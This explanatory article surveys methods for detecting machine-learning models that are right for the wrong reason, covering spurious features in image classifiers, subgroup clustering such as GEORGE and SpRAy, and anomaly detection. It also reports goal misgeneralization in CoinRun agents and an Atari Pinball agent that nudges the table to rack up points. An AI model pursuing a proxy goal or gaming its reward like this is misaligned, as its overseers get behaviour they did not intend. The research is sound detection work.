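# From clustering a model's features to detecting unintended reasons for its behavior

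## What does it mean for a model to be right for the wrong reason?

A machine-learning model is right for the wrong reason when its output is correct but depends on something its designers did not mean it to use. People usually discover this only when the unintended reason produces a wrong output. Two lines of research try to find it earlier by examining the numbers inside the model. One clusters those numbers to find groups of examples that nobody labelled. The other, mechanistic anomaly detection, flags outputs whose internal cause looks unusual. The problem they share is easiest to see in a classifier of bird photographs and a simple video game.

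### A bird classifier that uses the background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built an image dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to sort the birds into waterbirds, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, and landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land behind them. A classifier that used only the background would therefore get 95% of the training images right.

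The background is a *spurious feature*, a property that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. Spurious features also occur where nobody planted them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn marks around the lesions they already judged cancerous.

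Ordinary training does little to discourage this. It adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to reduce the average error over the training examples, with every example counting equally. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, so a network could misclassify all of them and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

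Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in this way, and it reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images. That is only slightly higher than the 95% it could get from the background alone, but the average doesn't show whether the network used the bird or the background. So they divided the test images into four groups, one for each kind of bird on each kind of background, and measured accuracy on each. Accuracy on the group where the network did worst, called *worst-group accuracy*, was 60.0%.

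The same network had classified every training image correctly, including the rare ones, so its training accuracy did not reveal the gap. Networks can rely on a spurious feature to varying degrees. If this one had used only the background, it would have misclassified every waterbird on land, but it got 60% of them right, so it must have used the bird at least some of the time. When the researchers stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background alone would give.

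Waterbirds is still used as a benchmark, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on it. This measure can be computed only if someone already knows which groups to score.

### An agent that runs right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game designed to test how well agents handle levels they were not trained on. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles, some of which move, to reach a single coin at the far right. Collecting the coin gives the only reward.

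In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions led to reward. The coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end, and the agent became good at reaching it. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

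Running right had become a *proxy goal*, an aim that matches the intended one in training but can differ from it later. Running *to the wall* would have fitted the training levels just as well, so Langosco and colleagues tested the agent on levels with an end wall it could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

The same network's critic, the component that estimates how much reward is still to come, pointed to a different proxy. Its estimate was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Anyone using the critic's output to predict the agent's next move would have expected it to stop at the wall, and would have been wrong every time. Reading a model's reasons off its internals can therefore mislead, because a number inside the network can carry information about a goal without driving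 the behavior.

The agent may not have ignored the coin as completely as short accounts suggest, including the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An agent that only runs right will still collect some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often, and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent blind to it would. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, against 55.50% for a policy of moving right and jumping at random. They attribute the difference to the trained agent dying or getting stuck less often, which is plausible. They also show it jumping against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. The two teams used different baselines, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but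 by Armstrong's figures the coin had at most a small effect on where the agent went.

Proxy goals can arise without reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask the user for. When the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model tended to ask a needless question first ("What's 6?"). Their definition of goal misgeneralization covers any trained system that, under new conditions, keeps the abilities the intended goal needs but behaves consistently with some other goal. Because the definition concerns behavior, it does not require the model to contain a representation of that other goal or anything like a desire for it. Methods that look inside the model therefore need experiments to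 establish whether anything identifiable in the network corresponds to the proxy goal.

Behavior under new conditions is often quite orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to fetch colored shapes in small mazes, some on one target and some on two targets in turn. They tested every agent on 276 pairings of objects and fitted a single score per object for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held out from the fitting, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features irrelevant to the second target.

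It is harder to predict which feature a network will rely on. Shape generally mattered more than color in Brown and Young's mazes. Yet when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The mazes and objects differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to trust a general rule about which proxy a network will learn.

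### Errors, reasons and goals

When a network classifies a gull on a forest background as a landbird, its output is wrong, and anyone with the correct label can spot the error.

If a network classifies a gull over the ocean as a waterbird *because of the ocean*, its output is correct but has an *unintended reason*, meaning an internal cause other than the one the designers intended. Comparing the output with the label cannot reveal this, because the two agree.

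A proxy goal is a property of the trained model, whereas an unintended reason is a property of a particular output. When the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, the CoinRun agent makes no errors, even though it has the proxy goal throughout the run. The proxy goal causes errors only under new conditions.

Counting a model's errors is a poor way to count its unintended reasons. An unintended reason may never lead to an error if the spurious feature and the intended one always occur together while the model is in use. Many errors also have nothing to do with unintended reasons. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view of its surroundings upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of ability rather than the pursuit of a different goal.

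### Why testing the outputs is not enough

A classifier that identifies birds by the bird itself and one that identifies them by the background always give the same answer on images where the bird and background match. Any score computed from those answers is therefore the same for both, and testing on more images of this kind would not change that.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize this for goals. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behavior is best for both under every condition used in training. They prove that in such an environment, a training method that selects only for performance, and is indifferent among agents that perform equally well, may return an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere while remaining fully competent. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and real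 training is not indifferent, since something about the network and the training process favored running right over reaching the coin. But that preference doesn't help a developer who doesn't know which goal it favors. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, similarly argues that if two hypotheses about a model predict identical observations under a test, no decision rule based only on those observations can separate them.

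Developers can distinguish the two reasons by adding test cases where they would lead to different behavior. Sagawa's team did this by balancing the backgrounds in the test images, and Langosco's team did it by moving the coin. Training on such cases can also reduce the problem. When just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to expose a particular kind of failure. They also show why running the tests once isn't enough. When they trained the same systems repeatedly, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, the resulting models performed equally well on ordinary test data but differently on the stress tests.

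But somebody has to suspect an unintended reason before they can write a stress test for it. Backgrounds and coin positions are easy to suspect when the researcher chose them. Looking inside the model can help when nobody suspects the reason, because two models can produce the same output on every input and still compute it differently.

When an image enters a network, each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. These are the network's *activations*, which researchers also call its features or its representation of the input. Most methods read them at one chosen layer. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022), for example, takes them from the penultimate layer, just before the final decision. A classifier that relies on the background has to compute something about it, so its activations should contain a trace of the background. But a classifier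 that relies on the bird may also compute something about the background and then not use it, so finding a feature in the activations does not establish that the classifier relies on it.

A detector built on activations typically gives every case a score, with higher scores for cases that look more suspicious. The usual measure of how good the scores are is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen anomalous case above a randomly chosen normal one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) is one of the papers that use it. Four anomalous cases and five normal ones make twenty pairs, and if the anomalous case has the higher score in seventeen of them, the AUROC is 0.85. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and random scoring would give 0.5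 on average.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be tiresome to use, because most of its alarms may be false. Suppose one case in a thousand is anomalous, and a detector flags 90% of the anomalous cases and 10% of the normal ones. Out of 100,000 cases, it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

### What "before an error" can mean

The central question is whether methods that read activations can detect a proxy goal before it causes a visible error. The answer depends heavily on what "before" means, and researchers use the word in at least three senses.

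When new conditions make the two reasons disagree and the model is about to give a wrong answer, a detector that reads the activations during the computation might raise an alarm **before the output is finished**, in time to withhold the answer. For the bird classifier, this means flagging the gull in the forest while the network is still processing it. Johnston and colleagues describe a high-stakes version of the task, which aims to catch anomalous behavior the first time it arises in deployment. Catching it at this stage prevents harm, but the warning comes only after the dangerous input is already in the model.

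Behavioral tests may not yet have shown that a model is right for the wrong reason because nobody has thought to include inputs that would separate the two reasons, even though such inputs exist or would be easy to make. A developer who has a CoinRun agent but no levels with a moved coin is in this position. Even a vague internal signal would be valuable here, because the developer could use it to decide which test to write, and the test could then show which reason the agent relies on.

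By far the hardest demand is to detect the wrong reason **before any input exists on which the two reasons disagree**. Both reasons then give the same answer on every input from training, testing or use, so a method has only correct outputs to work with. Inputs that separate the reasons may appear later (if none ever could, the difference would never cause an error). Many techniques that look like solutions do not meet this demand. For instance, the method of Armstrong and colleagues first had to collect images from 50 CoinRun levels in which the coin had already moved. Their agent then collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, with no reward information from the changed game except one human choice between two candidate goals.

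## How does clustering a model's features find groups nobody labelled?

Sagawa and colleagues could score each group in Waterbirds separately because they had chosen the backgrounds. In most datasets nobody has recorded the property that divides the groups, and often nobody knows what it is. *Subgroup inference* estimates the groups instead, typically by clustering the activations of examples within each class.

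Sohoni and colleagues first presented their version, GEORGE, in 2020, and researchers still compare new methods with it. Most of its main scores come from photographs of birds and faces. The result most relevant to detecting unintended reasons comes from photographs of skin lesions, where the clusters separated images that the network had classified correctly.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average *loss*, a number that measures how far each output is from the label. Group-robust training minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

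$$\min_f \; \max_c \; \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i:\, z_i = c} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its class label, $z_i$ the subgroup it belongs to, $n_c$ the number of training images in subgroup $c$, and $\ell$ the loss.

For a Waterbirds classifier that looks only at the background, this raises the error that training has to reduce from 5% to 100%.

Sohoni and colleagues use a toy problem to show how minimizing average loss can fail rare groups. Each example is a pair of numbers. Most of class A lies near (4, 4), with a few examples near (−4, 2). Class B has the signs reversed, with most examples near (−4, −4) and a few near (4, −2). As the rare groups shrink, ordinary training of a linear classifier approaches a rule that adds the two numbers and checks the sign. That rule gives the common A examples a score of about 8 and the rare ones about −2, so it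 assigns the rare ones to class B. A rule that multiplies the first number by −1 and the second by 4 before adding would work for every group, giving both kinds of A examples a score of about 12.

The standard algorithm for the worst-group objective is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which raises the weight of any group whose loss is high during training. However, a large network can memorize the rare images. The worst-group training loss then falls to almost nothing, even if the network still relies on the background for new images. Researchers therefore add a strong penalty on large network weights, which makes memorizing harder. On Waterbirds, Sohoni and colleagues used a penalty 10,000 times the ordinary one.

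### How GEORGE estimates the groups

Group DRO needs to know $z_i$ for every training image. GEORGE substitutes a guess, in six steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, using only the class labels.
2. Run each training image through it and record the activations at the penultimate layer.
3. Compress each list of activations to two numbers with UMAP, a technique that draws a low-dimensional map in which close neighbors stay close.
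4. Within each class, divide the points into clusters. Try every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and keep the division with the best *silhouette score*. If a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster is $a$, and to the nearest other cluster $b$, its silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. This is close to 1 for a point deep inside a compact, isolated cluster and close to 0 for a point on a border.
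5. Over-cluster: split each cluster into five pieces, and keep a piece as a new cluster if it isn't tiny and its points have a better silhouette than before.
6. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keep the saved version with the best accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

Over-clustering is meant to catch small clusters, which standard clustering often missed even when they were well separated. These small clusters are frequently the rare groups on which a network does badly. But too many clusters break the data into meaningless fragments. On handwritten digits, worst-group accuracy fell from 96.3% with five clusters per class to 90.8% with a hundred.

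A network's output depends only on its activations, so if it does much worse on one subgroup than on another, its activations for the two must differ. This is a reason to expect the subgroups to form separate clusters.

Sohoni and colleagues used UMAP and over-clustering on only two of their four datasets, the digits and the skin lesions. On Waterbirds and the face dataset CelebA, they clustered a single number called the loss component, which is an image's position in activation space along the direction perpendicular to the network's decision boundary. It roughly measures how strongly the network favors one class over the other. They acknowledge that clustering this number is close to picking out the images the network got wrong. The bird and face results are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that activations contain useful information beyond the network's errors.

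### What it achieved on birds and faces

On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%.

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Only 6% of the blond people are men, and networks do badly on these men. GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 53.7%, whereas group DRO with the true group labels reached 89.3%. On CelebA, GEORGE did poorly even against two crude controls, in which the researchers ran group DRO using either the two classes or random groups.

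Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered embeddings from BiT, a network that other researchers had trained on a huge collection of images. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 87.3%, almost as high as with true labels.

But BiT is a separate model from the hair classifier whose behavior was in question. Its embeddings group photographs by what they show, which on CelebA happened to separate men from women. That separation helps with retraining, but it can't show whether the hair classifier was using gender. On the other three datasets, BiT did worse than the classifier's own activations, and on the digits its clusters never isolated the rare group. BiT was the better choice on CelebA, but GEORGE's silhouette criterion would have rejected it there, so someone without group labels would have had no good way to pick it.

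### Why rough clusters still help

The clusters matched the true groups only loosely. In every run on Waterbirds, one cluster contained at least 93% of the landbirds on water (a *recall* of at least 0.93), but about two thirds of that cluster were other landbirds (a *precision* of about 0.33). For waterbirds on land, recall was 0.91 and precision was 0.19.

The background-only classifier shows why such a cluster is useful. It misclassifies 5% of all landbirds, but in a cluster where a third of the images show landbirds on water, it misclassifies a third of the images. The objective therefore penalizes it more than six times as heavily as an average over all landbirds would. Including landbirds on land in the cluster does little harm, because a network that recognizes landbirds by the bird itself will classify them correctly too.

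Low recall would be more harmful, because any rare image that ends up in the big cluster is still outnumbered by ordinary ones and can continue to have little effect on training. Low precision is also harmful, since with perfect groups the same classifier would be wrong on every image in its worst group.

Developers can also use the clusters to spot a problem before any retraining. The ordinary network's accuracy on its worst Waterbirds cluster was 76.8%. This overestimates the true worst-group accuracy of 63.3%, but it is far enough below the overall 97.3% to show that something is wrong. On the digits, the task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and the researchers had made 8s rare on purpose. In many runs, GEORGE also produced a small cluster that nobody had thought of as a group, 7s written with a crossbar, on which accuracy was below 90%.

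### Skin lesions with a colored patch

The lesion photographs come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), and the task is to label each lesion benign or malignant. About half of the benign images contain a brightly colored patch, all from a single study of moles in children. Unlike surgical ink, the patch is correlated with a benign label.

Ordinary networks classified all the benign images correctly, with or without a patch, so a developer had no errors in that class to examine for problems. The networks did much worse on the malignant images, which were far fewer. Clustering the activations for the benign class still put images with a patch and images without one in different clusters more than 99% of the time.

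Clinicians normally choose their own threshold for treating a lesion as suspicious, so Sohoni and colleagues measured AUROC, which shows how well the network ranks malignant images as more suspicious than benign ones without fixing a threshold. It was 0.957 over all benign images and 0.922 over benign images without a patch. Since about half of the benign images have a patch, these figures imply an AUROC of about 0.99 for benign images with one. The overall figure made the network look better than it was because the benign images with a patch were very easy to tell from malignant ones.

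In 70% of the runs, the benign images without a patch split further. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The researchers had not defined biopsy cases as a subgroup, and recognized the cluster afterwards from records of how each diagnosis had been confirmed. AUROC on these lesions was 0.875. Sohoni and colleagues warn that a clinic choosing one threshold from the overall figures would miss more cancers than intended among such difficult cases.

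Retraining did not help on the biopsy cases, which shows that finding a group is not always enough to improve a model's performance on it. GEORGE scored 0.876 on these cases, and group DRO with the true patch labels scored 0.875. Even with those labels, training barely reduced the loss on images without a patch. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are harder to classify, which seems right given that doctors needed a biopsy to diagnose them.

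The case suggests, but does not prove, that the network was right for the wrong reason. Its activations encode the patch, and it does best on images that have one, which is consistent with using the patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. However, the patched images all come from one study of children, so they may share other properties that make them easy to classify, and the network could be using those instead.

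*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence about the patch itself. Their classifier has separate branches for easy and hard images, and it sent 99.7% of the benign images with a patch down the easy benign branch. Heatmaps show that the pixels influencing that branch were mostly in the colored patch, with few in the lesion. This isn't conclusive for Sohoni's network, because they examined a different one and show only a handful of images. A more direct test would be to paste a patch onto a malignant lesion and see whether the output changes. Still, the most likely explanation is that Sohoni's network produced correct outputs for an unintended reason, and a developer could have found the cluster without suspecting the patch.

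### Methods that start from errors

Other methods infer the groups from a network's mistakes. Just Train Twice (JTT), from 2021, trains a network briefly, lists the training images it misclassifies, and then trains a second network with extra weight on those images.

Garg and colleagues derive how well this should work. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the images have the background that goes with their class, and that the briefly trained network follows the background except for a small share $\epsilon$ of the time. The proportion of the errors that come from the rare groups is then

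$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this comes to about 72%, even though the rare groups make up 5% of the data. If $\rho = 1$, it is zero, because every background matches its class. Relying on the background then causes no errors, so any that remain have some other cause.

JTT has to stop training its first network while the errors are still informative. Sagawa's ordinary network eventually classified every training image correctly, which left no errors to list. Developers usually choose when to stop by using validation images with group labels. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports that without those labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA drops from 81.1% to 40.6%, about the same as with ordinary training.

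Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), also from 2021, uses errors less directly. It takes a trained reference model and searches for the split of the data that most strongly violates a consistency condition. In effect, the model is too confident on one part of this split and not confident enough on the other. If the model fits every example with almost no loss, changing its confidence barely changes the loss on any part, so no split strongly violates the condition. EIIL therefore also needs a model that still fits some of its training data badly.

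In the lesion photographs, the ordinarily trained network's errors were all on malignant images, so a list of its errors would not have revealed the patch. When Garg and colleagues ran JTT on this dataset, AUROC on the biopsy cases fell to 0.827, compared with 0.875 for ordinary training. A likely reason is that JTT gave extra weight to images unrelated to the weak subgroup. EIIL scored 0.877, about the same as ordinary training.

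Networks may still treat rare examples differently after the errors have disappeared. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) trained a network on Waterbirds until rare and common images could no longer be told apart by their loss, then blurred every training image and checked whether the predicted class changed. The prediction changed for about 70% of the images in the two rare groups, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar's explanation is that the network classifies common images by a shared rule that survives blurring, but has memorized the rare ones by fine details that blurring removes.

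The images whose prediction changed roughly matched the rare groups, with 36.6% precision and 70.4% recall. Kumar then retrained the network, sampling equally often from the images whose prediction had changed and those whose prediction had not. By Kumar's counts, this would raise the share of waterbird examples with land behind them from 5% to about 26%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. This supports the idea that rough groups are often good enough, but the result comes from one dataset and one training run, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur.

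Kumar's signal works without errors but needs counterexamples, because a network can't memorize a waterbird on land if it has never seen one. GEORGE has a similar limit because it clusters within a class. If every benign lesion had carried a patch, the patch would not have divided that class. Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* that both GEORGE and EIIL assume every class contains every subgroup. In one of their examples, all the 2s in the training set are purple and all the 4s are green or red, so a rule based on color works as well as one based on shape. Their solution needs a second, unlabelled set of images that includes the missing combinations. A developer who has such images may have no errors yet, but does have inputs on which the two rules give different answers.

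### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods do much better than GEORGE on the standard benchmarks without using group labels. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compute each class's average activations and look for examples that lie closer to the other class's average than to their own. They treat these as the rare group, estimate what each class would look like if both groups were equally common, and adjust the features and the classifier accordingly.

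They also work out when clustering should succeed in a simple model of the data. Let $\rho$ again be the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the class, and let $B$ be the strength of the spurious feature relative to the intended one. The rare examples cross to the other class's side when $(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1$. With $\rho = 0.95$, $B$ only has to exceed about 1.05. But a spurious feature weaker than the intended one never meets the condition, so a network could rely on it to some degree without this method detecting it.

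Luo and colleagues cluster features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They then fine-tune an image generator to make more pictures of the kinds that are rare in the training data. Garg and colleagues go back to using training errors. Their network sends training images it misclassifies to a hard branch and those it classifies correctly to an easy branch. It keeps these branches after training, so the branch a new photograph goes to shows which kind of image the network has treated it as. On Waterbirds, 82% of landbirds on water ended up in the hard landbird branch.

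Some of the highest scores still depend on group labels. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers groups in the training data from how much closer each example lies to its own class's average than to the other class's, then fits the final classifier on validation images that have group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses group labels for training as well, so its result indicates roughly how well a method can perform with full group information.

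| Method | Basis for the groups | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sohoni and colleagues (GEORGE) | Clusters along the loss component | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| JTT | Early training errors | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| EIIL | Split that violates consistency | Validation | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Nearest class average | None | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| Garg and colleagues | Training errors | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
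| Kumar | Output changes under blur | None | 80.8% | – |
| Luo and colleagues | Clusters of CLIP features | None | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Distance to class averages | Validation, including fitting | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Park and colleagues | Given labels | Training and validation | 91.2% | 91.4% |

Differences of a point or two in these worst-group accuracies mean little. Ordinary training on Waterbirds scores 57.3% in Kumar's paper and 73.2% in Luo's, a larger gap than the differences between most of the methods. The worst group in CelebA's test set is 180 blond men, so one percentage point is about two photographs.

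A method that uses no group labels can also benefit from how its data was collected. Li and colleagues learn their adjustment from the validation images. On Waterbirds, half the validation images of each kind of bird have the unusual background, compared with 5% in training. Their method doesn't need labels showing which images those are, but it benefits from having more of them.

When validation labels are available, they can matter more than the inferred groups. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of inferring groups and found worst-group accuracies of 68.95% and 78.85%. After they refitted the final layer on labelled validation images, both versions scored between 90% and 91%.

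Every score in the table measures accuracy on groups that someone had already named, which is a harder problem when the goal is to find unknown reasons. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) notes that such labels sometimes miss the subtle biases a model has learned. Discovering the crossed 7s or the biopsy cases would not raise a method's score on Waterbirds or CelebA.

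The best recent results are also more informative about a classifier's data than about its reasons. Luo's clusters, like BiT's, come from a different network's features, so they would be the same whichever classifier a developer was checking. ExMap, a 2024 method that also needs no group labels, is more closely tied to the classifier because it clusters heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the classifier's outputs. Garg and colleagues list it at 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

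## Can clustering sort outputs by their reasons?

GEORGE separated lesion photographs with a colored patch from those without one, but this did not show whether the network used the patch. Sorting outputs by their reasons requires clustering something that reflects how the model arrived at each output. Two lines of work from 2018 and 2019 came close to this, one by clustering explanations of individual decisions and the other by searching for tampered training data.

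### Horses and source tags

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes local image patterns and applies a linear rule. They were almost equally good at finding horses. The neural network's average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse photographs above the rest, was 81.60%, and the Fisher vector classifier's was 80.45%.

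The researchers then computed a *relevance map* for each decision, which shows how much each pixel contributed to it. Their technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output score for "horse" and works backward through the model:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is unit $i$'s contribution to unit $j$. If a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from the units below, those units get relevance 4 and 2. At the end, each pixel has a share of the original score.

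The neural network's relevance was mostly on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was often on a small tag in the bottom left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and almost nobody had noticed in nearly a decade of using the benchmark.

Editing the images confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer labeled the photograph "horse", while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labeled the picture "horse".

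The benchmark's test photographs had tags too, so a model that relied on them still scored well. From the maps, the researchers could see the problem before it showed up as errors, and they could work out which test image to make.

### Clustering the maps

Checking thousands of maps by hand is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar maps:

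1. Compute a relevance map for every image in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of images.
4. Use the pattern of links to estimate how many clusters there are and which maps belong to each.
5. Show the clusters to a person.

Step 4 is *spectral clustering*. Let $W$ be a matrix with a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix holding each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L = D - W$ equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which makes some of these eigenvalues slightly larger than zero. A jump after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue, for example, suggests four clusters.

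Separate clusters can reflect the same reason. SpRAy found four clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for horse images. In one, the relevance was on a horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it was on the source tag, with one cluster for portrait photographs and one for landscape. The tag probably formed two clusters because the maps record position, and the tag appears in a different place on portrait photographs than on landscape ones.

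The researchers also ran the same analysis on the photographs and on the neural network's maps. In both cases the eigenvalues indicated a single cluster. The tagged photographs stood out only in the maps of the classifier that used the tag. Unlike clusters of photographs, clusters of relevance maps depend on the classifier, so they can reflect its reasons.

The researchers had already found the source tag by looking at individual maps before SpRAy exposed it, so a better test of the method is a problem it found in the neural network. This network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. Around aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy found a cluster of aeroplane images in which the network was using the padding. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. Changing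 the padding strongly affected the network's output.

Relevance maps can also correct a wrong guess based on accuracy. The neural network's performance on horses seemed to depend on whether a photograph contained a hurdle, but the relevance maps highlighted the horse and rider rather than the hurdle. Photographs with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, so the horse's pose is a more likely explanation.

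The maps were also useful for understanding a game-playing agent. A network trained on Atari Pinball scored better than humans, but its maps showed no relevance on the flippers. It was nudging the table to keep the ball rolling over a high-scoring switch, without ever triggering the tilt penalty. Watching enough games would also have revealed this, but the researchers argue that the maps made it obvious after one game.

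### How well SpRAy works on harder cases

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scaled up SpRAy by plotting its intermediate results as a two-dimensional map, where a person can look for clusters.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried to use SpRAy to get group labels for nine image datasets with known spurious features. Eight of these had only 800 training images, with 8 in each of the rarest groups. For four of the nine datasets, they could not get labels good enough to use.

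The failures included both datasets in which gender predicted hair color. Gender shows up in many parts of a photograph, including beards, makeup and the shape of the chin, so the maps did not fall into clear groups. Some of the successes needed extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the spurious feature could have reproduced them.

Imperfect labels also made retraining less effective. In one dataset of microscope images of ovarian follicles, a follicle's size happened to predict its maturity. Group DRO raised accuracy, averaged over the groups, from 72.5% to 79.2% with the true labels, but only to 73.5% with SpRAy's labels.

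Another problem is that a pixel map shows where the relevant information is but not what it is. In a tissue sample, the color of the stain and the shape of the cells occupy the same pixels. Delzer and Bender therefore also clustered relevance at deeper layers, where different internal features can represent color and shape.

The most consistent method in Delzer and Bender's study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, does not use clusters. It uses an image generator to change each picture just enough to flip the classifier's answer. An expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If a bolder watermark makes the classifier switch to "smiling" while the face is still not smiling, the classifier was using the watermark. In this study, the expert was a classifier trained on balanced data. Delzer and Bender cite earlier experiments in which the method worked even when the spurious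 feature matched the class in every training image. This is possible because the method generates images in which the spurious and intended features indicate different classes, but it needs a good generator and an expert that recognizes the intended feature.

### Flagging a single unusual explanation

SpRAy sorts a collection of past decisions. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use such a collection to judge new decisions one at a time. For each training image in a class, they compute the relevance of every feature in one layer of the network. They then fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to these lists of numbers:

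$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Here $\nu$ is the list of relevances for one decision. Each Gaussian represents one typical way of recognizing the class, with center $\mu_i$, spread $\Sigma_i$ and share $\lambda_i$. A low $p(\nu)$ means the explanation is unusual. Subtracting the nearest center from $\nu$ shows which features the network used more or less than normal. For one photograph of a flamingo, the network relied more than usual on water and less on the color red.

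Relevances distinguished related classes better than activations did. Dreyer and colleagues took groups of related animal classes and tested whether the mixture for one class could detect images of the others as anomalies. Across three networks, AUROC was 0.71 to 0.83 with relevances and 0.56 to 0.61 with average activations. But the anomalies were pictures of different animals, so the test does not show how well the method separates two reasons for the same correct answer.

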